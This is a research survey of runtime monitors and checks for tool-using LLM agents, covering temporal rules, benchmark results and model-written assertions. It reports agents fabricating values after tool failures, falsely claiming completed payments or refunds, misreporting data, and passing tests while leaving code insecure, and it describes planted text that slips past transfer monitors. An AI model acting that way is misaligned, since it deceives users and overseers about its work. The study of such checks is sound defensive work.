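The language has no operators for time. A programmer can still test the history, because a condition is a function in ordinary code that can receive the trace, but the rules Wang and colleagues describe mostly concern one action or the current state. Their largest test gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories, with 58 programs in total, the agent's code didn't contain the intended flaw. Without those programs, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or 91%, which fits the paper's figure of over 90%. After reviewing the 333 flagged programs, Wang and colleagues allowed 58 as harmless. With a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task, and success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

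In Agent-C, the payment rule takes two lines:

```
Before(pay(invoice = i), True, approve(invoice = j), i == j)
not Seq(pay(invoice = i), True, pay(invoice = j), i == j)
```

The first line requires an earlier approval of the same invoice, and the second forbids two payments of one invoice. When the model writes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to check whether any continuation could still meet all the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and generates another. With open-weight models, it can go back to the start of the tool's name. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so for their models Agent-C prompts again from the start.

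Kamath and colleagues tested it on τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark that Reddy and colleagues used for their gates. Success here counts only tasks that the agent completed within the rules:

| Model and task | Conformance without → with | Success without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
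| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |

Kamath and colleagues also wrote the same policies as AgentSpec rules. With these rules, Qwen3-32B reached 84.1% conformance and 37.4% success on the retail tasks, though a specialist in AgentSpec might have written better rules. Across the retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised Qwen3-32B's average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds.

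The 100% conformance rate follows from the design, since the harness runs only calls that the solver has accepted. It covers only the rules that Kamath and colleagues wrote down, so a missing rule can't lower it. An agent that never calls a tool also satisfies every rule that only forbids actions. On the airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed every time but failed more than half of them.

Xiao and colleagues tested their own rules by replaying 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken a company's procedures. The rules caught 75.1% of these runs. Correcting the most influential event in the traces raised this to only 75.4%, so nearly all the misses came from gaps in the rules.

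ContrAgent's rules are assume-guarantee contracts. The assumption describes what the agent's environment must provide, and the guarantee describes what the agent must then do. For the invoice agent, the assumption could be that the approval service returns valid approvals, and the guarantee could be that the agent pays only approved invoices. ContrAgent tracks the two separately, so when something goes wrong, its report shows whether the service or the agent was at fault.

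Its main live test was SOPBench, which has seven kinds of customer service, with 40 tasks each. Some tasks are permitted and some forbidden. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the averages were:

| Setup | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

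The prompt and the judge also stopped many permitted tasks. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks. ContrAgent still blocked 98%, though completed tasks fell to 68%. The monitor added 0.135 seconds per task, compared with 1.34 seconds for the judge.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, is more pessimistic. It found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way of enforcing rules, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study it cites, a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents then found other unsafe routes, and in most settings they finished under 5% of their tasks safely and correctly. This is only one study, and the survey gives most of the field's main claims its lowest rating for certainty. Agent-C and ContrAgent did much better, perhaps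 partly because both tell the agent why a call failed. ContrAgent's messages can also name the step to take first.

### Replaying recorded traces

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested monitors without running any agent, by replaying published traces from existing benchmarks through MonPoly, a monitor for first-order temporal logic. Their five general rules have the same form as the payment rule. Each requires an earlier approval for a class of risky action, such as deleting data or moving money.

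| Recorded runs | Flagged |
|---|---|
| STAC: attacks assembled from harmless-looking calls | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| AgentDojo: successful attacks through planted text | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo: runs with no attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

The software is unlikely to be the source of error, because two other monitors, one with a machine-checked proof, also flagged exactly 347 STAC attacks. The problem was that none of the traces from the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval. The rule "no risky action without approval" therefore had the same effect as "no risky action", and a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. On the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of ordinary runs, because ordinary banking tasks also involve moving money.

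AgentDojo has no approvals because the user sends only one message per run and can't answer a proposal. In τ-bench, users and agents converse, and Kekatos and colleagues found that in 52.5% of 1,980 runs, the user gave permission before the agent changed any data. An approval rule could check for these permissions, but τ-bench doesn't label attacks.

A rule that used more of the history did better. It flagged a bank transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in earlier account data. This rule raised alarms on 24% of ordinary banking runs, compared with 44% when every transfer was flagged, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. For the invoice agent, such a rule would stop a payment to an account number that appears only in an email, but it would miss error (d) if the company had paid the other supplier before.

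An attacker can also write into the history. When Kekatos and colleagues added one line, formatted like an account record, to the text the agent read, 94% of the flagged transfers passed. They then changed the rule to trust a recipient only if it came from the reply to a lookup the agent had made. After this change, none of the planted lines worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. The two versions give identical results without an attacker, so an ordinary test would not have shown which one was sound.

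The benchmarks from which Kekatos and colleagues replayed attacks don't record the time of each call, so the team wrote its own short logs to test deadlines. Under a rule that consent expires after 24 hours, MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and rejected the same export 48 hours after consent. This shows that MonPoly's language can express such rules, but the test didn't measure how often real agents break them.

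The choice of rules seems to matter more than the logic. Both studies used R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe. The five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Xiao and colleagues drew their contracts from R-Judge's own list of risks. These contracts flagged 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of the records they flagged were unsafe.

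### Deciding what counts as an approval

The automaton for the payment rule reads the events "approve" and "pay". A trace contains tool calls and text, so a program or model must first decide which of them count as an approval. If that decision is wrong, the monitor can give the wrong result even though it applies the rule correctly.

The monitor used by Kekatos and colleagues identified approvals by matching words in tool names. At first, the pattern "ack", meant to match acknowledgements, also matched tools for the messaging service Slack, and tools that only read data counted as approvals. Correcting these errors raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. Even so, a matching name is weak evidence of approval. In one STAC attack, the agent called a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deleted the data. The monitor counted the first call as an approval and raised no alarm.

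Tool names indicate an approval in 6 of the 483 STAC attacks, whereas a strict search of the users' messages finds approvals in 39 attacks and a looser search finds them in 70. The approval came before the harmful step in only three attacks.

Agent-C has a similar weakness. For policies that require the user's consent, Kamath and colleagues added a tool, `action_confirmed`, whose only effect is to record the consent in the trace. The agent itself calls this tool, so if the model misreads "let me think about it" as a yes, it records consent that the user never gave. The solver then accepts the next call, and the run still counts as fully conformant.

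ContrAgent avoids part of the problem by using conditions that ordinary code can decide, such as whether a tool returned success. Xiao and colleagues must still assume that the harness reports events faithfully, and they exclude rules that depend on facts in a database or on the meaning of free text.

For payments, the harness itself can create the approval event when a manager presses a button. Kekatos and colleagues recommend tying each approval to the exact recipient and amount. Otherwise, a manager could approve 1,860, the agent could change the invoice to 1,680, and the payment would still satisfy the rule that an approval must come first. A second temporal rule that forbids editing an invoice after its approval would also prevent this.

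### Rules that conflict and rules that never apply

Rules that make sense separately can be impossible to follow together. Suppose one rule requires the agent to eventually email a receipt to every supplier it pays, and another forbids all email to outside addresses. If the agent pays an outside supplier, it must break one of the rules.

Xiao and colleagues look for conflicts between contracts before a run by testing whether any trace could satisfy all the assumptions and guarantees at once. If no trace can, their program lists the smallest groups of contracts that clash. It doesn't report a conflict if the assumptions exclude each other, as with one contract for domestic suppliers and another for foreign ones, because those contracts never apply together.

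The test can miss conflicts that depend on a trigger. In the email example, a trace with no payments satisfies both rules, so the test passes. The conflict appears only once the agent has paid someone. The designer can find it in advance by adding "eventually pay" to the formulas and running the test again.

A rule that never applies produces no alarms, so the agent appears always to obey it. If a programmer renames the payment tool from `pay` to `pay_invoice` without updating the rule, the monitor stays in "Unapproved" or "Approved" no matter how often the agent pays. In the offline study, the rule against switching off protections never fired on AgentDojo, because no tool there does that. Most of the 136 STAC attacks that the monitor missed ended in an action outside the five classes, such as changing a calendar entry.

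The remedy, similar to the "not evaluated" status for rules between fields, is for the harness to count how often each rule's trigger occurred as well as how often the agent broke the rule. A payment rule with no triggers in a month of payments is probably attached to the wrong name.

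## Wrong outputs that pass every local check

A check can run on every invoice, contain no bug, and still accept a wrong output. A locally well-formed error is a wrong output that satisfies every type, range and schema check applied to it alone. Let F be the set of outputs that pass all these local checks. Let z be everything else that the harness compares the output with, such as a purchase order or the list of earlier payments. A wrong output y then belongs to one of three groups:

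```
malformed            y is not in F
breaks a relation    y is in F, but no correct run could give y alongside z
consistent           y is in F, and some correct run could give y alongside z
```

Errors in the last two groups are locally well-formed. Error (a), the total written as text, is malformed. Error (b), the gross total of 1,680, is a valid amount but breaks a relation, because the net total and tax in the same record add up to 1,860. Error (e), the misread item with recomputed totals, is consistent if z contains only the record. If z also includes a purchase order for 1,860, error (e) breaks a relation.

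An exact check, by definition, accepts every consistent error. Often an independent source could reveal the error, but no check uses it. In other cases, nothing the harness can read would distinguish the error from a correct result, so no check in the harness could catch it.

### Ten errors and five kinds of check

The table assumes that each check is well written and uses records the model did not produce. "Further query" means sending a tool the same query again, sending it a related one, or reading a record back.

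| Error | Type or range | Gate | Cross-field rule | Further query | Sequence monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed value: (a), the total as text | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Plausible wrong value: (b), 1,680 | No | If it requires the exact order total | Yes | No | No |
| Repeated action: (c), the second payment | No | Yes | No | If the bank already lists the first | Yes |
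| Wrong entity: (d), the other supplier | No | If the order names the supplier | No | No | Only if the payee is new |
| Consistent misreading: (e), 1,740 | No | If it requires the exact order total | No | No | No |
| Omitted item: half the rows of a ledger | No | No | If the reply includes a total | If it asks for the row count | No |
| Stale data: a supplier's old bank account | No | If it reads the current register | No | If the second source is current | If the rule requires a fresh lookup |
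| Invented value: an amount no tool returned | No | If each value must appear in a tool reply | Only by luck | No | If a lookup must succeed first |
| Misunderstood request: paying a disputed invoice | No | Only with the user's confirmation | No | No | Only with the user's confirmation |
| False claim: "paid", with no payment | No | No | No | Yes | If a payment call must come first |

Type and range checks catch only the first error in the table. Each of the other errors has at least one check that can catch it, but most of these checks need a source outside the output, and for the misunderstood request that source is a person.

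### Wrong entities and wrong values

Error (d) usually escapes only because no gate reads the purchase order. But if the company ordered by telephone and the invoice doesn't show which of the two similarly named companies sent it, no gate can catch the error until someone asks the supplier.

An agent can also pick the right entity without enough information to know that it is right. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that use a web browser while receiving images from the user's point of view. Some of its tasks leave unclear which item the user means. In 69 of the 78 successful runs reviewed on such tasks, the agent chose an item while at least two plausible candidates remained. It received a clarifying answer in only three. A test that checks only whether the final choice is correct counts these guesses as successes, so it overstates how reliably the agent will choose between, say, two suppliers.

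A plausible wrong value may contradict a source that the agent has already read. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes an airline passenger who falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the profile, which gave the membership as "regular", but still wrote "Gold member" in its summary for the human colleague taking over. The benchmark gave the agent full marks because the database was unchanged. The error went undetected only because no check compared the summary with the profile. That comparison would be easy if the summary had a separate field for membership status, but is harder in free text.

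Error (e) contradicts both the printed invoice and the purchase order, so a check could in principle catch it unless the company's only record of the price is a blurred scan.

### Missing and outdated data

Every row in a list can be correct even when other rows are missing. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made selected tool calls fail. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a file. The agent added them up correctly and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

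When a tool returned partial data as if it were complete, the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 38.3% of runs. When the operating system refused access to a file, the agent did so in only 15.3% of runs, and in 78.1% it gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable.

Kaynar and colleagues then added code that checked whether the values in an answer had appeared in a tool reply and recalculated sums from the rows the agent had received. Across all faults, this reduced wrong assertions from 17.3% to 13.4% of runs. But with partial data the rate was 40.7%, slightly higher than without the checks. Recalculation doesn't catch the revenue error because it uses the same half of the rows and gives 32,000 again.

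The check doesn't detect the missing rows because it uses the same incomplete reply as the agent. A separate query for the number of rows, or a control total from the sender, would reveal the gap. If the rows were already missing when the company received the file and the sender supplied no total, no check in the pipeline could detect the omission.

Stale data has the right form because it was once correct. Suppose a supplier changes banks and the harness reads the old account number from a saved copy of the register. Reading the current register reveals the error if someone has updated it. If the supplier has not told the company about the change, no internal record can reveal the error.

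In the personal-assistant agent that Wu studied, an old alert stayed in the chat history as an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about software architecture. The model treated the alert as a current task and told the user to give a background program access to the whole disk. A timestamp would have helped only if the harness also had a rule about how long an alert stays relevant.

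### Values that no tool returned

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what a model does when a tool returns nothing usable. Each question asked for a value that only the tool could supply, such as the balance of an invented account. The researchers forced the model to call the tool and then returned an unusable reply. They counted the answer as dishonest if the model asserted a value that the reply did not support, or if it refused but blamed a nonexistent policy or limitation.

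Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt telling it to base its answers on the tool's value, gave dishonest answers to 14.10% of 688 questions. The rate depended heavily on what the tool returned:

| Tool reply | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Error status (server error or timeout) | 0% |
| Success status, but cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Success status, but empty | 8.1% |
| Success status, but the needed field is missing | 14.0% |
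| Success status, but outdated or unavailable | 18.6% |
| Success status, but corrupted | 23.3% |
| Success status, but the value is redacted | 45.3% |

Some of the counted errors are easier to catch because the answer repeated the unusable text, giving "#Zx!!" as a balance, for example. A type check would reject that in a numeric field but accept an invented balance of $4,182.30. To catch the invented balance, the harness has to compare it with the tool's reply, which is already in the trace. In principle, the harness can catch any invented value this way, provided it can tell which values should come from a tool.

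The results also suggest a simpler remedy, in which the harness validates the reply and turns an unusable one into an explicit error. The model would then receive the kind of signal that led to no dishonest answers in this test. Sethi and colleagues propose this as future work. They instead tested a prompt that required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. But every reply in the benchmark was unusable, so the test can't measure how often a model would wrongly write `FAILED` after receiving good data.

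### False claims of completion

An agent can also report work that it has not done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success. In one example, an airline agent announces a $686 refund that does not appear in the database.

Ordinary code can produce the same error. In Wu's system, a weekly review job fell back on a simple text filter when its model call failed. The filter sent leftover headings as the review, and the code recorded that a model had written it. The result was plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

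A false claim need not escape, because the harness can read the database back to look for the refund or the payment.

Advani measured how common such claims are in 9,876 recorded runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. False success accounted for 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. In telecom, the simulated user can also check the state of the system, which may discourage or expose false claims. But telecom is the only domain where the user can do this, and it had just 15 cases, so other differences between the domains could explain the result.

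The labels came from searching each agent's last message for phrases such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled". A run counted as a false success if the message contained such a phrase and no admission of failure, but the final database was wrong. The category may therefore include runs in which the agent acted but changed the wrong thing. A human review of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them.

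Language models were poor at detecting false success. Advani measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and none of the five judge models exceeded 0.65 with any prompt, even one that included the full task specification. The judges tended to take confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished. They included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better.

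A much simpler classifier based on word statistics reached about 0.83 on tasks it had not been trained on. If a company reviewed 10% of runs, the classifier would find 72% of the false successes, and the best judge would find 13%. But half the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms, and it did much worse when trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. Where the database is available, reading it directly is more reliable than either method.

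### Misunderstood requests and the user as a check

Suppose a manager writes "deal with the invoice for 1,860". The agent pays the right supplier the right amount, once, but the manager wanted to dispute the invoice because the goods had arrived damaged. The invoice matches the order and had not already been paid, so every gate allows the payment.

Suresh Babu and Shukla (2026), in *GIST-CMTF*, call it wrong-goal execution when an agent follows a valid series of steps towards something the user did not intend. One of their examples is the request "take care of this email", which could mean answering, archiving or deleting it.

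A check that reads only the request and the company's records cannot catch a misunderstood intention. Two managers could write the same words about the same invoice when only one of them wants the agent to pay it, and the check would have to allow both payments or reject both.

The claim no longer holds once the harness can send the manager a question. The manager's answer supplies the missing information, and a gate can block payment until that answer arrives. The error then goes undetected only if nobody asks, or if there is a mistake in the question or the answer.

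Suresh Babu and Shukla tested a program that lists the possible goals of a request and estimates how likely each one is. The program asks the user if the likeliest goal has a low score or is too close to the second. They used 120 artificial tasks and seven models:

| | Always act on the likeliest goal | Ask when the goal is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal, all tasks | 19.4% | 2.5% |
| Wrong goal, ambiguous requests | 46.8% | 2.1% |
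| Wrong goal, clear requests | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| Needless questions, clear requests | 0% | 16.8% |

Asking the user for clarification removed most of the errors on ambiguous requests. It helped less on clear ones, probably because the program doesn't ask when it is confident, even if it is wrong. The harness should therefore require confirmation for actions such as payments, regardless of the program's confidence estimate. In these tests, the answer to a question always supplied the missing information, but real users may give another unclear answer.

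Agents left to choose their own questions often ask ones that don't address missing requirements. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests computer-use agents with simulated users who leave some requirements unstated. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement.

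A user can also confirm something false. In one case from Cao and colleagues, a tool returned a flight departure time of 23:00, but the agent told the user 5 PM and repeated the error in its final summary. The user said yes, and the agent booked the flight. In another case, the user agreed to pay 69 dollars and the agent charged 209. The harness can prevent both errors by writing the summary from the tool's data and the arguments of the pending call, then running exactly that call after the user agrees. For the invoice, the message should say that the agent is about to pay and include the recipient and amount, so that the manager can notice that "pay" is wrong.

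Even an accurate summary helps only if the user reads it carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three plans each from an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a lock or renting a flat. Two of the three plans broke a stated requirement. The assistant first asked half the participants two questions about their preferences.

| | No questions first | Two questions first |
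|---|---|---|
| Average time reading a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty plans where the user named the error | 38% | 30% |

The difference in the last row may be due to chance. But users who weren't asked questions also missed most of the errors, even though the requirements were on screen beside the chat. Users who answered questions accepted wrong results more often when the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it concerned another topic (43%). Asking questions can therefore improve the agent's understanding while making the user less careful about the result. These decisions were hypothetical, and people might read more closely before paying with their own money.

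Frequent confirmation can also put users off delegating to an agent. One participant in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself".

### Successes that hide violations

The final state of a database can be right even though the agent broke rules or gave the user false information on the way. Cao and colleagues call this corrupt success. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, then had GPT-5 examine each successful run for violations. The examination covered whether the agent:

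- followed the company's policy and described it correctly
- reported data and its own actions correctly
- respected the user's instructions and answered their questions.

Between 27% and 78% of successful runs contained at least one violation, depending on the model and the type of task. For GPT-5 on retail tasks, the success rate fell from 79% to 58% when runs with violations were no longer counted as successes. The share of tasks it solved in all four attempts fell from 58% to 24%.

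A single violation of any severity disqualifies a run. A manual review of all 131 flagged airline runs confirmed about 95%, but did not measure how many violations the judge missed. Many of these errors pass the benchmark only because it doesn't compare the agent's statements with the tool replies. Others, such as a misleading account of a policy, are harder to catch with a rule.

Program code can also pass its tests and still be unsafe. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) studied seven agent systems as they wrote or repaired code with known security risks. In one task, the agent had to fix a program that inserted outside text into a system command, which lets attackers run their own commands. The agent limited the text's length but kept the dangerous call. The program passed because its tests used only harmless text.

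Of 1,030 recorded runs, 252 passed the available tests but looked suspicious to a security scanner or a risk score. Manual review confirmed 170 of them as insecure:

| Type of flaw | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary protection was missing | 82 | 48.2% |
| The repair created a new weakness | 52 | 30.6% |
| The protection was incomplete | 36 | 21.2% |

Several of the systems used one model as a reviewer, but it rarely flagged the flaw in the confirmed cases. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model. The scanner or risk score caught the flaws, so they passed the tests because there was no other source to check against. The count excludes flaws that neither the scanner nor the risk score detected.

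### Twenty-two incidents in daily use

Wu's study recorded such errors outside a benchmark. The personal assistant had 22 silent incidents in eight weeks despite 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks on its code and settings. The incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the system's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures.

In the longest incident, backups to an external disk were failing. The operating system also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which the diagnosis recorded as normal. In another incident, the assistant told a user that the user's software project had released a new version. The model had inferred this from a list of research papers it received as background. The list was accurate but did not explain how the papers related to the project.

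An audit of the first 15 incidents asked what the existing checks could have done:

| Question | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Would the checks at the time have fully caught it? | 0 of 15 |
| Would they have given a partial warning? | 2 of 15 |
| Did the checks overlook that kind of problem altogether? | 12 of 15 |
| Would checks added afterwards largely block a repeat? | 13 of 15 (87%) |

The checks may have been useful despite the zero, because an error they caught in time never became a silent incident and so could not appear in the sample. The 87% is a judgment by the assistant's one human operator and the AI system that helped run it, not a count of prevented repeats. Still, the audit suggests that these checks were much better at blocking known errors than at anticipating new ones.

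Wu found that 67 of the checks had been running an empty piece of code, which always passed, for months. A deliberate fault exposed the mistake when it failed to trigger a newly written check. Breaking a rule on purpose is a simple way to find out whether its check works, and a company can do this with a test invoice.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

These studies report shares of different things:

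| Study | Reported rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| Advani, τ²-bench | 3% to 48% | Failed runs |
| Advani, AppWorld | 75.8% | Failed runs in which the agent stated whether it had succeeded |
| Cao and colleagues | 27% to 78% | Successful runs |
| Bai and colleagues | 16.5% | All valid runs, on tasks chosen for their security risks |
| Sethi and colleagues | 14.10% | Questions for which the tool returned nothing usable |
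| Kaynar and colleagues | 17.3% | Runs assigned a tool fault |
| Wu | 0% prevented | Incidents that the checks had already missed |

False successes occur in failed runs, while corrupt successes occur in runs scored as successful. The 616 false successes on τ²-bench are 35.6% of the failures but only 6.2% of all runs. The AppWorld figure, from a benchmark of everyday app tasks, excludes two of the four agent designs because they always reported success when they finished.

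The share of calls affected in practice also depends on how often the faults introduced deliberately in these tests would normally occur. If a tool returned unusable data in 1% of calls, a dishonesty rate of 14.10% would affect about 0.14% of calls. The 14.10% also depends on which failures were tested. It is an average over equal numbers of eight failure types, and would be 18.8% without the two types that returned an error status.

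Faults with similar names can have different effects. A shortened reply led to dishonest answers in 3.5% of Sethi and colleagues' tests, while partial data led to wrong assertions in 38.3% of Kaynar and colleagues' runs. The shortened reply was visibly missing the requested value, whereas the rows left in the partial data looked like a complete table.

To estimate its own escape rate, a company has to compare a random sample of accepted invoices with the originals. If an accountant checks 300 and finds no errors, the true rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce at least one error in a sample that size about 95% of the time.

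## Assertions written by models

A company has to write many more checks to close the gaps in its existing ones, and a language model can write dozens from a few instructions. Like checks written by people, these can be wrong.

### How well programmers write checks

For *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990), Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall hired 24 graduate students for a week to add self-checks, which are assertions inside the program itself, to eight of the missile-interceptor programs from Knight and Leveson's earlier study. Three students worked on each program, each using a separate copy.

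| Result | Count |
|---|---|
| Students whose checks detected any fault | 9 of 24 |
| Known faults detected, across all copies | 6 of 60 |
| Previously unknown faults detected | 6 |
| New faults introduced while adding the checks | 22 |

The students added more faults than their checks found. Some checks reported errors that did not exist, and others would have caught an error if the student had put them elsewhere in the program. But the programs were hard to check because their remaining faults were rare, and a million test cases had not revealed the six unknown ones.

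*An Empirical Study on Software Error Detection*, a follow-up by So, Lim and colleagues, suggests that much of the benefit came from reading the code. Across four of the programs, the students had found 11 of the 17 errors known by the end, but they noticed seven of those 11 while reading, before any check ran. Two-person teams that only inspected the code found 14. A company that has a model generate its checks loses this benefit unless someone also reads the code.

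One student overlooked an error while reading but wrote a valid check that would have caught it. The check never fired because none of the random test cases triggered the error. So a check that doesn't fire in testing may still be useful.

McCluskey's two-year study of flight-control software in the 1980s, *Development of an Aviation Software Testing Methodology*, found that assertions would detect 87% of the errors the researchers had deliberately introduced. These were typical programming errors, whereas Leveson and colleagues' programs contained faults left after extensive testing. Assertions can therefore catch a much larger share of inserted errors than of the errors that remain in practice.

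### Checks from prompts and grades

Developers often find a model's mistakes by trying out a prompt, then add instructions to prevent them. If someone adds "copy the gross total as printed, do not calculate it" to the invoice prompt, the model has probably been calculating it. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) turns such edits into assertions. It compares each version of a prompt with the previous one, asks GPT-4 what the change requires of a good reply, and then asks GPT-4 to write a Python function that tests each requirement. When GPT-4 was asked for the functions in a single step, it left out some obvious ones.

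GPT-4's assertions were uneven in quality. For instructions such as "avoid unrelated ideas", it wrote code that searched the reply for phrases such as "unrelated", but a reply can easily go off topic without using them. Users ran the public version more than 2,000 times and clicked the download button in only 48 runs, but they could also copy the code from the screen, and nobody counted those copies.

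*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, which adds a person to the process. A model suggests criteria, the user edits them, and the model writes several candidate assertions for each one. Meanwhile, the user grades a sample of outputs as good or bad. EvalGen selects candidates that tend to reject the bad outputs and accept the good ones, then shows the user how well the chosen set agrees with the grades.

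### Choosing a small set of assertions

A few prompt edits can yield more than 50 candidates, many of them redundant or wrong. SPADE selects the smallest set F that meets two limits:

```
minimise    the number of assertions in F
subject to  coverage(F) ≥ α   and   false alarm rate(F) ≤ τ
```

The set rejects an output if any of its assertions does. Suppose a developer has labelled ten correct invoice records and three wrong ones: the total as text (a), the total of 1,680 (b) and the consistent misreading (e). The model has proposed four assertions:

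| Assertion | Wrong records caught | Correct records rejected |
|---|---|---|
| N: the gross total is a number | (a) | None |
| S: the totals add up | (a), (b) | No. 4 |
| P: the gross total appears in the PDF's text | (b), (e) | No. 7 |
| O: the gross total equals the order total | (a), (b), (e) | Nos. 2 and 7 |

The developer wants to catch all three errors and reject at most one correct record in ten. O catches all three but rejects two correct records. S and P together also catch all three, but each rejects a different correct record, so the pair exceeds the limit too. The answer is N and P, which together catch all three errors and reject only record 7.

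With four candidate assertions, a person can try every combination, but 50 candidates give about 10¹⁵ combinations. Shankar and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A standard solver is quick enough for tens of assertions and fewer than 100 labelled examples.

The selection of assertions is only as reliable as the labelled examples. If an assertion rejects none of ten correct records, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, since a rule with that rate would pass all ten about 5% of the time. The sample may also lack examples of some errors. In the toy case, a rule that the currency must be EUR, GBP or USD catches nothing, so the method drops it. SPADE therefore has a second version that also penalizes a set for each dropped assertion, unless the chosen ones already catch everything it would, so dropping the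 currency rule no longer reduces the total penalty. SPADE uses GPT-4 to identify which assertions make others redundant, and uses the labelled examples to discard some of GPT-4's wrong answers.

On nine pipelines with about 75 labelled examples each, the second version selected 14% fewer assertions than simpler methods and had a 21% lower false alarm rate. These results were obtained with GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2024, and they reflect the selection method more than current models' ability to write checks.

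### Rules generated from policies and code

More recent work starts from written policies. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes a pipeline that turned four policy documents into rules for about $20 in total, taking between 30 minutes and three hours per document. Experienced people need five to eight minutes per rule, which adds up to tens of hours for the same work. The pipeline is clearly cheaper, but that doesn't show that its rules are correct.

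There are few measurements of how well models write assertions. The nearest known one, according to *NOMOS*, is a test in which a model wrote AgentSpec rules for robots. The rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. At those rates, they would stop about 71 of 100 hazardous actions and raise about three false alarms.

In *AIR* (2026), GPT-5 wrote rules for coding agents, robots and agents that operate a computer. It received a description of the agent and its tools, three rules written by developers, and examples of risky tasks. Nobody corrected its rules. They worked well overall, but some fitted only the examples and others were too abstract to apply to a concrete risk. The examples came from the same dataset as the evaluation tasks, so the rules may do worse on unfamiliar tasks. Kamath and colleagues report that leading models can translate written policies into Agent-C's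 rule language.

Weng and colleagues derived their expected postconditions from a third starting point, descriptions of what a piece of code should achieve. The agent that wrote each description had to ask whether every statement in it would still be true if someone replaced the current parser, schema and checks. For the invoice agent, "the total is the amount the supplier asks for" passes this test, while "the total contains a comma" does not.

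Reviewers agreed closely on the results, with agreement scores between 0.91 and 0.99, where 1 means full agreement. However, the derived postconditions could easily miss a requirement that the description left out. The study did not measure how many wrong replies these conditions would catch if a harness ran all of them.

### Validating the validator

A generated assertion is a model output, so it needs a check. If a model also writes the check, that check must be verified too. Model-written tests do not establish that the assertion is correct if they rely on the same interpretation of the task as the assertion.

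*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a system in which a model splits a policy into parts, such as the person, the action and the conditions, and writes an access rule from them. The system generates tests from the same parts and fills in any missing test values so that they satisfy the rule. If the model misreads a condition in the policy, the rule and its tests can contain the same mistake, in which case every test passes.

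A better safeguard in the system is two pieces of ordinary code that read the original policy. If the policy contains the phrase "their own records", the code checks for a condition that the requester owns the record. If the policy includes a status such as "pending", the code checks for a condition on the status. This catches two common omissions, but only where the policy uses wording that the programmer foresaw.

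A safety test in *Executable Governance for AI* has a similar problem. A model judged an assistant's replies against the generated rules, so the test measured whether the assistant followed the rules but didn't check that the rules matched the law they came from.

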